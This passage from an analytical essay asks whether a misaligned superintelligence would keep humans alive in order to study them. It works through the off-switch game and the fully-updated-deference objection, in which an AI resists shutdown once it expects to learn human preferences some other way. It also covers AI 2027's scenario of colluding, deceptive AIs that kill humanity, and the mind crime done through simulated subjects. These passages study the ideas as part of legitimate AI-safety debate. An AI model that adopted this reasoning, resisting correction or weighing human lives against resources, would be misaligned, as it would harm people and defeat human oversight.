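The larger difference is that type specimens are usually dead. Scientific American's *Animal species named from photos* raises the possibility of choosing a living animal, but zoologists have rarely needed one, and the owl that settled the question had been dead for more than a century. An AI that followed museum practice would have reason to preserve human bodies and brains, which would take far fewer resources than keeping people alive.

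## When the motive would lapse

Even an imperfect substitute can end an AI's reason for keeping people alive for study. An AI that weighed information by its usefulness would keep them as long as

V(living people and substitutes) − V(substitutes alone) > C

Each V is the result the AI expects if it learns what it usefully can from those sources and then decides. C is what it could achieve through the best other use of the extra resources that living people need. The motive lapses when the left side falls below C. This could happen because the AI has learned what it needed, its substitutes have improved, or it has found something better to do with the land and energy.

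The AI has to look further ahead than the next study. When it repeated its study of probe designs, the second, third and fourth studies raised its expected payoff by 3.2, 6.4 and 1.5. If each study uses resources worth 4, the AI should still run the second, because the second and third together add 9.6 and use only 8. Similarly, one dull century of human history would not end the motive if the AI expected later centuries to make up for it. The AI should stop once no further period of study, however long, would be worth the resources it used.

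### An AI that defers in order to learn

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model of an AI that has a use for people only because they know what they want and it doesn't. In the model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person without being sure what that is. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Let U be how good the plan is for the person, compared with 0 if the robot is off. Only the person knows U.

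A rational person allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore always gets the better of U and 0, and its incentive to wait is

incentive = average of max(U, 0) − max(average U, 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this incentive is the value of information again. The person's decision shows the robot whether U is positive, and the formula measures how much better the robot expects to do by learning that first than by deciding now. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

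Suppose the plan is worth 10 if people like it and −10 if they don't:

| Robot's confidence that people would like the plan | Expected result if it acts at once | Expected result if it asks first | Incentive to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If asking lowers the robot's payoff by 0.5, perhaps because people take a while to answer, the robot stops asking once it is more than 95% sure. If people make the wrong choice one time in 20, the robot also does better to ignore them once it is more than 95% sure, even if asking doesn't lower its payoff. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that people make more mistakes when less is at stake, but they also find that a confident robot stops deferring to an unreliable person. They give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the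 toddler it is taking to preschool.

They conclude that developers could make AI safer by leaving it uncertain about its goals. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that an AI which defers to people in order to learn from them will stop when it has finished learning, and might not wait that long. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI now knows that blue is wrong, but it can't tell which of the other two is right. Suppose that the right product scores 100 and the wrong one 0. The AI has three main options:

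- **Guess, or make half of each.** It can expect 50.
- **Let people switch it off.** They know what they want but are less capable, so suppose the AI expects them to achieve 70.
- **Stay on, find out what they want and then make it.** If finding out costs 5, it gets 95.

The AI would let people switch it off if it had only the first two options. Adding the third makes it resist, even though it is still just as uncertain, because it expects to learn the answer later and can do so without obeying anyone. Alexander also tells a shorter version as a joke, in which the AI needs living people only to answer one question. It asks them their favourite colour, hears that it is red, kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

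Designers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can never find out what people want by observing them. Arbital argues that the AI would then learn nothing from people's behaviour, so it would have no reason to defer to them and would go by the average of the remaining possibilities. An AI that studies people for other reasons may likewise stop with many questions unanswered, because it thinks that nothing people do will help to answer them.

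Stuart Russell, who co-created the off-switch game, disagreed with the objection when Alexander put it to him. He thinks an AI designed this way would let people switch it off in the end, for the reasons the original paper gives. He adds that teaching an AI to learn human values is progress, just as writing a method for finding square roots is better than guessing them. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full list of them, but says this doesn't make the AI any easier to shut down if the rule leads it to the wrong goal.

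If the AI learns the right goal, it can stop deferring to people without harming them, because the goal itself includes keeping them alive and well. The titanium-cube maker has no such goal, so once it has learned what it needs from people, keeping them has drawbacks and no further benefit.

### What it costs to keep people

In If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a person needs about 100 watts to live. This is a sound figure for food, since 2,000 kilocalories a day comes to 97 watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an AI that captured all of it could compare its options as follows:

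| What the AI provides | Power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 10,000 people | 1 megawatt | 3 parts in 10²¹ |
| Food energy for eight billion people | 800 gigawatts | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ |
| The energy that civilisation uses today | About 20 terawatts | 5 parts in 10¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | About 174,000 terawatts | 5 parts in 10¹⁰ |

The second row is too low for an actual population, because it leaves out the energy needed to grow the food. If crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food, eight billion people need 80 terawatts of light. The last row agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's figure that Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. (The percentage they also give is 100 times too large.) Leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up about 200,000 times as much energy as everyone's food contains, and most of that sunlight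 falls on oceans, deserts and clouds.

Keeping humans alive may set an AI back more through delay than through energy use. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that it would mainly slow the AI's industrial expansion. He guesses that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI would therefore lose well under a billionth of the resources it could ever reach. Preserving the Earth undamaged would take more resources than keeping people in shelters, though probably still under a billionth, and keeping people only as emulations might take about a trillionth.

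Greenblatt stresses that these are rough guesses, but they are plausible. Distant galaxies are moving away, and some pass out of reach forever while an AI delays. If it loses one part in five billion of what it could reach each year, it loses about one part in 60 billion by waiting a month. But a tiny share can still be a large amount. A billionth of a galaxy of 200 billion stars is 200 stars, and a cube-maker would want the cubes it could make from them.

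Keeping people alive would take the largest share of an AI's resources at the beginning, when it had only the Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an AI could use the oceans to cool its computers and the rest of the planet to build probes. Living people would also be most informative then, because the AI would not yet have scanned anyone. Once it controlled the solar system, keeping people would take a much smaller share of its resources, but it would also have less left to learn from them. The motive could therefore lapse early because the AI wanted the resources for something else, or late because studying people no longer told it enough.

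### What it costs to keep records

Records would take up very little room. A list of one brain's connections needs about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, so eight billion lists need 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored files in DNA at about 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, records of everyone alive would weigh:

| Type of record | Data per person | Weight for eight billion people |
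|---|---|---|
| List of connections | 1 petabyte | About 40 tonnes |
| Compressed microscope images | 16,000 to 22,000 petabytes | 600,000 to 800,000 tonnes |
| Raw microscope images | 2 to 2.8 million petabytes | 75 to 105 million tonnes |

Forty tonnes would fit on one large lorry. Even the raw images would weigh about a thousandth as much as Turchin's space station for all of humanity. The experiment kept many copies of each strand of DNA. If an AI kept one copy and stored two bits in each letter, the lists would weigh less than 20 kilograms. Turchin's estimate of a few milligrams for storing information about humans seems too low for brains. At two bits per letter, five milligrams of DNA in total would hold about 300 megabytes per person, roughly enough for a transcript of everything someone says in a lifetime.

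Making the records would take the most resources. Imaging one human brain at today's speeds would take about 300,000 microscope-years. If each microscope uses a kilowatt, the scan takes as much energy as the person's body would use in three million years. For scanning someone to use less energy than feeding them for a century, an AI would need to make the process 30,000 times as efficient. A superintelligence could probably do this, since no known law of physics rules it out, but until then keeping people alive might use less energy.

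Running an emulation on today's chips would also take far more power than a living body uses. But an AI could run the emulation only when it had a question, whereas living people need food every day.

### Why a small cost still needs a reason

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could keep people alive with very little of its resources. They reply that you could also easily keep 41 stones in your house, but you almost certainly don't. Most people never feed the nearest anthill, though they could spare the sugar. Likewise, an AI would keep people alive only if it wanted that outcome, or its consequences, more than anything else it could do with the 800 gigawatts required.

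They add that sparing the Earth would take deliberate effort. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would have to leave a gap that followed the Earth around its orbit, which is difficult because panels closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. The AI would also have to direct the panels' waste heat away from the planet, or the heat would kill everyone living there.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the AI would keep people alive just because doing so takes little energy. But the argument from study does offer a reason, and when so little energy is needed, even a weak reason might be enough. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that living people will some day supply a useful fact that no record contains, and that this fact would raise the cube-maker's output by one part in a million. The expected gain is one part in a trillion. That share of the Sun's output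 is nearly 500 times the energy in food for eight billion people, but only about a 450th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The AI would therefore have reason to keep people in efficient habitats, but not to spare the planet.

If 10,000 people were as likely as all of humanity to supply a fact the AI wanted, this motive would give it reason to keep only those 10,000 alive. So the motive can lapse for everyone else long before it lapses for them.

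Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs which took over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, though study is not among the reasons he gives. He expects the motive to come from the AI caring slightly about people, or from trade with others who do. He also lists ways in which a small motive could fail:

- **Impatience.** A month's delay could seem very costly to an AI that strongly preferred results now.
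- **Competition.** If several AIs were racing to expand, one that slowed down to protect people might lose a large share of the resources to its rivals.
- **Neglect.** An AI might never get around to such a minor goal, just as people and organisations rarely deal well with their own smallest priorities.

Each of these would also threaten people an AI wanted to keep for study. Overall, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people now alive and have a 25% chance of causing human extinction.

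### The case for waiting

An AI that saw no present use for living people might still have a reason to keep them alive for now, because it could find a use later and extinction is hard to reverse. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, whether to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if better information may arrive later, the developer has an extra reason to wait, because the land can still be developed then. The extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value.

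Suppose an AI can gain 10 by using people's matter and energy now, or 9 if it first explores more of the galaxy. There is a 2% chance that exploration will reveal a use for living people worth 300, perhaps because they help the AI understand an alien rival. Otherwise, living people are worth nothing to it. If the AI had to choose now between keeping people permanently and using their resources, it would use the resources, since 2% of 300 is 6, which is less than 10. But if it can explore before choosing, it expects 2% of 300 plus 98% of 9, or about 14.8, so waiting is better than taking 10 now.

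Records change the calculation. If the AI could get a share *r* of the 300 from records, then using people's resources now and keeping the records would be worth

10 + 6*r*

Relying on records is better than waiting if *r*, the share of the value they supply, is more than about 80%. If waiting loses only 0.1 instead of 1, *r* has to be about 95%. The less a superintelligence loses by waiting, the better the records have to be. It might lose less than a billionth of its resources, so even a small gap in its records could be a good reason to keep some people alive.

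Option value is probably the best argument for delay. It is strongest for an AI that has only texts and videos, or one that has made scans but not yet checked them. It is much weaker for an AI that could grow new people from stored genomes and restore their memories from scans, because that AI could reverse much of the extinction. But it could never bring back anyone it had failed to record, so it would still have a strong reason to scan everyone before doing anything drastic.

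The AI could not be sure what its scans had missed, so keeping a few thousand living people as well would be a sensible precaution.

Waiting also has value only while the AI expects to learn something that could change its decision. Waiting is not completely reversible either, because galaxies that move out of reach can never be reached again, and people left free to experiment might build a rival superintelligence.

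### The endings that writers foresee

In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, the motive to keep records of people outlasts the motive to keep them alive. The United States and China race to build superintelligence, and their misaligned AIs secretly agree to design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which most people come to trust. By early 2030 its robot factories have filled the special economic zones and large parts of the ocean. It builds around people for about three months, then finds them too much of an obstacle and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Robots scan the victims' brains and store copies "for future study or revival". AI 2027 adds in a footnote that "arguably" only a few people actually died.

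Consensus-1 kills people because they get in the way, not because it has finished learning about them. It doesn't strictly need their land, since, according to another footnote, it could take material from Mercury and the asteroids if it had a reason to preserve the Earth. The scans are a precaution that takes little effort. An AI that valued the knowledge highly would presumably scan a few living people first and test the results, but the story includes no such test.

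An interest in research does not protect anyone in this story either. Consensus-1 exists partly to serve an earlier AI, Agent-4, whose drives include gaining knowledge and producing impressive research. It covers the Earth with laboratories and particle colliders. It also breeds human-like creatures, as different from people as corgis are from wolves, which sit in offices and approve of everything it does. In the scenario's other ending, a Chinese AI wants to collect certain kinds of information and work on interesting research tasks forever, and it regards the Chinese population as an annoying obstacle. A story is weak evidence about what real AIs would do, but this one was meant as a serious forecast, and its knowledge-seeking AIs have little interest in living people.

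Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, but they don't rule out that it would keep a record of humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine it preserving people's brains or storing a file that describes how their atoms were arranged. It might occasionally run emulations in a controlled setting. They consider most of these endings unhappy, including one where aliens buy a copy of the record.

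The chance to sell records of humans would give the AI little reason to keep anyone alive, because it could sell copies of a single record to any number of buyers. Living people would be worth more only to aliens who wanted the originals. One reader who replied to Greenblatt gives a 5% to 10% chance that an AI would care about human survival because of some kind of trade with aliens. The reader thinks this would require many aliens to be kind in a very specific way, regretting the loss of humanity so much that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for it.

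In the ending Musk hopes for, humans spread to other planets and remain worth watching. This is the only one of these endings in which the AI needs living people and not just a record of them, because it wants to know things that haven't happened yet. How long it would keep them depends on how quickly human history becomes less surprising. Schmidhuber expects AIs to lose interest once they understand life. Suppose the next century of human history is worth a million times what the AI gives up to let it happen, but each later century is worth half as much as the one before. The motive then lapses after 2,000 years. If human history stayed equally surprising, the motive would never lapse.

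## What life as a research subject would be like

Even if the motive never lapsed, the AI would still have to decide how to treat the people it kept. Hopes about this often run four outcomes together:

- Some humans survive.
- The people now alive survive.
- People live freely, choosing their own work, partners and governments.
- People live well.

The human species could survive without the people now alive, and without freedom or a good life for its members. An AI could kill everyone now alive and raise new people from stored embryos. Free people can also live badly, as most did before modern medicine, and a good zoo provides food, safety and company without freedom.

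So far, the argument from study mainly supports the survival of some humans. It supports the survival of everyone now alive much less, because even the most demanding studies described above would need only about 100 million people. Whether it supports freedom or welfare depends on how a researcher with no affection for people would get the best results.

### Hens and laboratory mice

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in If Anyone Builds It that an AI which kept humans for some purpose of its own would probably treat them like farmed chickens. Hens have survived in enormous numbers because people still have no better way to make eggs. But factory farmers care mainly about the number of eggs, and they keep the hens in miserable conditions because that is cheapest. Farmers have also bred hens to lay faster, and meat chickens to have breasts so large that some of the birds can't walk. Cattle farmers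 don't let their animals choose their mates, because that would reduce future profits.

To create an inbred strain of mice, scientists mate brothers with sisters for at least 20 generations, until the mice are almost genetically identical. This makes experiments more efficient. If breeding halves the spread of a trait, a researcher needs only a quarter as many animals to detect the same effect. Doing the same with humans would take about 500 years, but an AI could clone people instead. It would then have little use for the varied people now alive, except as a source of cells.

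A researcher may also want to do harmful experiments. Modern scientists don't remove parts of healthy people's brains to find out what each part does, or raise groups of children without language to see whether they invent one. Human records therefore contain much better answers to questions that can be studied harmlessly than to questions like these. If an AI had studied all the records, many of its remaining questions would be ones people had been unwilling to investigate. As its records improved, a larger share of the value of living subjects might come from experiments that hurt them.

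*The Interests of Digital Minds* points out that in the United Kingdom every project that experiments on living vertebrates, even mice, must have a licence. Such laws restrain human scientists, and they exist because people care about animals' welfare. Scientists were already very interested in mice, but that interest alone did not protect the animals.

A critic in the 2012 debate pointed out that an AI's scientific interest would not protect the length or quality of its subjects' lives, whether they were simulated people, brains in vats or people in a staged world like that of *The Truman Show*. The critic expected their lives to be short and their living standards to be as poor as in the past, presumably because the AI would be recreating history.

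### Why a researcher might leave people alone

An AI that wanted to know how humans naturally live would ruin its own data by caging them, because miserable people are a poor guide to how people normally behave. This is a weakness in the comparison with hens, since a miserable hen's eggs are much like any other hen's.

Research on apes supports this. *How Abnormal Is the Behaviour of Captive, Zoo-Living Chimpanzees?* (2011) reports that all 40 chimpanzees observed in six zoos showed some abnormal behaviour, such as rocking repetitively or eating faeces. More natural enclosures, less predictable meals and the company of other chimpanzees seem to help, but some of this behaviour persists even in the best zoos. The paper suggests that captivity itself may be a basic cause.

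In *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, Kalan and Tennie (2026) review a long dispute between researchers who study apes in captivity and those who study them in the wild. Most captive apes can't patrol a border, hunt or drive off predators. Wild chimpanzees live in communities of 20 to 100 or more, in territories that typically cover 5 to 27 square kilometres, according to *How Sanctuary Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Use Space*. No enclosure can reproduce those conditions. Captive apes also do things that nobody has seen in the wild. Some bonobos pluck out each other's hair, and chimpanzees have hoarded stones to throw.

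Humans would probably be even harder to study in captivity, because so much of what they do depends on having real choices. A mock election among prisoners would teach an AI little about how people choose a government that can tax them or send them to war.

Keeping more captives would not remove the error that captivity itself causes. Suppose captivity changes the share of people who have some trait by five percentage points. An estimate based on a million captives would be wrong by about five points every time, while one based on a random sample of 400 free people would be within five points of the truth about 95% of the time.

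The AI could try to measure this error and subtract it, but the error varies from case to case:

- **Orangutans** explore objects more in zoos than in the wild. *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (2025) concludes that some measurements of captive apes' abilities may not apply directly to wild ones.
- **Jays** seem to get worse at solving problems in captivity. *Captive jays exhibit reduced problem-solving performance compared to wild conspecifics* (2019) found only two earlier studies that had made a statistical comparison between captive and wild animals on tasks of this kind.
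- **Chimpanzees** differ even between one kind of captivity and another. Forss, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues (2020), in *Chimpanzees’ (Pan troglodytes) problem-solving skills are influenced by housing facility*, tested 59 of them. On average, those in a sanctuary did better than those in a zoo at two tasks and slightly worse at a third.

An AI would therefore need free people to compare with its captives on each new kind of question.

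A superintelligence would also have reason to keep its distance from the people it studied. Kalan and Tennie explain that researchers usually get wild apes used to human observers, and that doing so can infect the apes with human diseases, make them easier to hunt and change how they behave. A superintelligence could presumably watch people through sensors too small for them to notice.

The strongest optimistic argument is that an AI would have to leave people free in order to study them well. To find out how human societies develop, it would have to leave at least one whole society alone, with its own land, laws and disputes, and let it make mistakes. This is a much better argument for freedom than the claim that humans are interesting, because it explains why the AI would lose something by controlling them.

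### The chimpanzee reserve

Elon Musk often compares humans' future with chimpanzees' present situation. In the interview with Isaacson that aired in October 2026, he said that a superintelligence might have little wish to rule people. According to Huxiu's summary, it would observe them from a distance, like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. In Ifeng's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), the comparison is instead that people don't usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. This version relies on the AI's indifference, as does Schmidhuber's comparison of people with ants. Only an AI that wants to observe people, as in Huxiu's version, has a scientific reason to protect them.

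Musk has also used the comparison as a warning. In Axios's *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* (2018), he said that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than other primates, it pushed them into a very small habitat, so few of them are left. The two uses are compatible, because a reserve can save a species that has already lost most of its land and members.

When Musk mentioned the reserves in February 2026, Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for. Musk answered that an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation. He said the best guide to a good future was probably Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people who live more or less as they please. Patel had already pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but have not expanded the chimpanzees' territory. Musk's hope therefore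 depends on an AI treating people much better than people have treated chimpanzees, and scientific interest doesn't explain why it would.

### Undisturbed but not well off

An AI could leave its human subjects alone without protecting them from harm. At Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall studied chimpanzees, one community destroyed a neighbouring one between 1974 and 1978 by killing its males. Researchers recorded the attacks and learned a great deal about chimpanzees from them. But when polio broke out in 1966, Goodall's team had given the chimpanzees vaccine hidden in bananas, because they cared about the animals. An AI that wanted only an accurate record would have had no reason to help, unless the epidemic threatened to end the study.

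Observers can do terrible harm just by continuing to observe. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, to see how the disease developed without treatment. Doctors told the men they were receiving treatment. Penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, but the researchers withheld it because curing the men would have ended the study. The study continued until 1972, when a newspaper report caused a public outcry. An AI studying how famines end or how societies recover from epidemics would have the same incentive to withhold help.

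Living conditions would also depend on what the AI counts as natural. Researchers who criticise captive studies often say that apes should live in conditions like those in which they evolved. Kalan and Tennie quote a primatologist who said even of a well-known group of wild chimpanzees in Guinea that "their environment was quite artificial". By that standard, almost everyone alive today lives in an artificial environment. An AI interested in humans as products of evolution might prefer small bands of hunter-gatherers without modern medicine. In the hunter-gatherer societies that anthropologists have studied, nearly half of children died before adulthood.

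An AI that was curious about history might find comfortable human lives dull. Musk argued in his interview with Patel that the most interesting outcome is the most likely, because he thinks dull simulations get switched off. This is not very reassuring, since wars and revolutions are usually more interesting to read about than decades of peace.

### One group among many

The argument for leaving people alone also doesn't show that the AI would leave everyone alone. *What animals do not do or fail to find* gives an example of what observation can miss: when an animal moves to a new area and soon starts taking shortcuts, an observer can't tell whether it worked out the routes itself or followed other animals. The paper quotes the primatologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call as saying that it is impossible to control all the relevant factors in the wild. It adds that experimenters also work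 with captive apes because it isn't always ethical to interfere with wild, protected ones, a concern that wouldn't restrain an AI indifferent to welfare.

Human scientists study apes both in the wild and in captivity. Kalan and Tennie argue that the two kinds of research complement each other, because studies of wild apes show the variety of ape cultures and studies of captive apes show the abilities that make culture possible. The study of orangutans similarly concludes that the differences between captive and wild apes are themselves informative, which gives a researcher a reason to keep both. Experiments on captive apes can also be very unnatural. *Of Great Apes and Magpies* describes one from 1961 in which a chimpanzee had to press levers for food pellets, up to 450 times a day. At about that time, Goodall was beginning to study wild chimpanzees at Gombe.

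A free population might therefore be the control group, the subjects a researcher leaves untreated for comparison. Suppose an AI wants to compare one such group with *k* others, each of which it treats in a different way. If people vary equally in every group, it gets the most accurate comparisons overall by making the control group √*k* times as large as each of the others. The share of people it leaves alone is then

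1/(1 + √*k*)

An AI that ran more experiments to learn about humans would leave a smaller share of them to live freely. With one experiment, that share would be half. With 100 it would be about 9%, and with 10,000 about 1%. In the last case, an AI with eight billion people would leave about 79 million alone and assign nearly 800,000 to each experiment.

Some experiments might be pleasant, since an AI could want to know what people do when they have everything they need, but it would have just as much reason to study what they do when they lack things they need.

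An AI that wanted to preserve humans, and not just study them, would create a different problem, because it might change the traits it disliked. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online companion, points out that people protect nature selectively, campaigning for pandas but paying little attention to the giant earwig. Some people might also want to change what they preserved. For example, some flies have larvae that eat living animals, and people might engineer those flies so that their victims felt less pain. An AI might likewise find some human states of mind abhorrent and breed people who had no music or never felt lonely. Scientific interest offers a little more protection against such changes, because a control group is useful only if the researcher doesn't alter it.

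### Mind crime

An AI might stop experimenting on living people once simulations gave it the same answers with fewer resources. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) discusses a related argument that people who cause suffering are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they are the most efficient way to produce meat, so they might disappear if growing meat from cells became cheaper.

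An important difference is that meat grown from cells has no brain, so nothing suffers when someone produces it. A detailed simulation of a person is useful because it reproduces what the person's brain does, and that may include suffering.

Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to conscious minds inside its own computations. In an example Sotala and Gloor take from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI simulates humans in enough detail that they are conscious, puts them in various situations to study psychology and society, and then destroys them. None of this is visible from outside the AI.

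Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains how an AI could create a person without anyone intending it. An AI trying to predict people would look for the most accurate model of them, and that model might be so detailed that it was itself a person. The same could happen when the AI tried to predict an alien civilisation. This is a particular risk for an AI that studies humans to anticipate aliens, since it would try to model both.

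Such an AI might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, perhaps many times, to estimate how often intelligence arises. Sotala and Gloor point out that this could repeat the suffering of wild animals throughout evolutionary history. Humans would appear only at the end of each successful run.

### The simming problem

Banks explores the same danger in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), one of the Culture novels that Musk recommends. Advanced civilisations in the book simulate the future before making important decisions. They can answer most questions with formulas that predict how a group will react, but some questions require them to model each individual in detail. *AI Needs Us?* quotes Banks's explanation that a simulated person who behaves realistically enough must also hope, suffer and love, so switching off the simulation amounts to genocide. The novel calls this the Simming Problem.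 *Dan Nexon on The Hydrogen Sonata* says that the more accurate the simulated people are, the harder it is to distinguish them morally from real ones.

A few of the civilisations in the novel create whole simulated worlds and delete them when they have finished. Others think deletion is acceptable if it is instant and comes without warning. Most either avoid making such detailed simulations or commit to running them forever. The civilisations also disagree about whether they have a duty to tell the inhabitants that they live in a simulation.

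The cautious civilisations face a dilemma only because they care about the people they simulate. An indifferent AI would have no moral reason to hesitate, and probably no practical one either. Free humans could cooperate with an AI or try to resist it, but it could take whatever it wanted from simulated humans, who would have no way to retaliate.

### Why substitution could increase the harm

Moving research from living people to simulations could make the total harm much greater, because an AI that needs little compute to simulate each person has reason to simulate more of them. Suppose an AI runs 1,000 simulations to learn how often industrial societies destroy themselves within a century. If each simulated world has eight billion people, and everyone dies in half of the worlds, the AI will have simulated four trillion violent or premature deaths, 500 times as many as killing everyone on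 Earth would cause.

Those deaths matter only if simulated people have experiences. If Searle or the integrated information theorists are right, an ordinary computer could run all 1,000 worlds without hurting anyone, and replacing living subjects with simulated ones would be a great improvement. But even a 1% chance that simulated people are conscious gives an expected toll of 40 billion deaths, about five times the number of people now alive.

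The best reason to expect less harm than this is that detailed simulations use more computing power, so an AI would use the simplest model that answered its question. A survey of opinions, or a forecast of how many people will move to cities, may not require simulating anyone who can feel. The AI would need more detail to study how particular people think, suffer or change under pressure, and a conscious subject would have the most to fear from those studies.

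Many simulated lives might also be happy. Sotala and Gloor use a deliberately simple scale that counts a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and no life as 0. By this measure, an outcome is worse than extinction if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones. An AI that simulated ordinary modern societies might create more happiness than misery, whereas one that specialised in famines, wars and torture would not. What it simulated would depend on the questions it wanted to answer, and its subjects' welfare would matter only if it affected the answers.

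A commenter on Dekan's essay, *AI Needs Us?*, warned that surviving only in simulations would still mean losing control of the future, with the death of most people and possibly suffering on a large scale. Cruel experiments on a simulated subject could also continue indefinitely, whereas a living person eventually dies. An AI could save a copy of someone's mind before an experiment and restart from that copy any number of times, and the subject would never remember the earlier runs.
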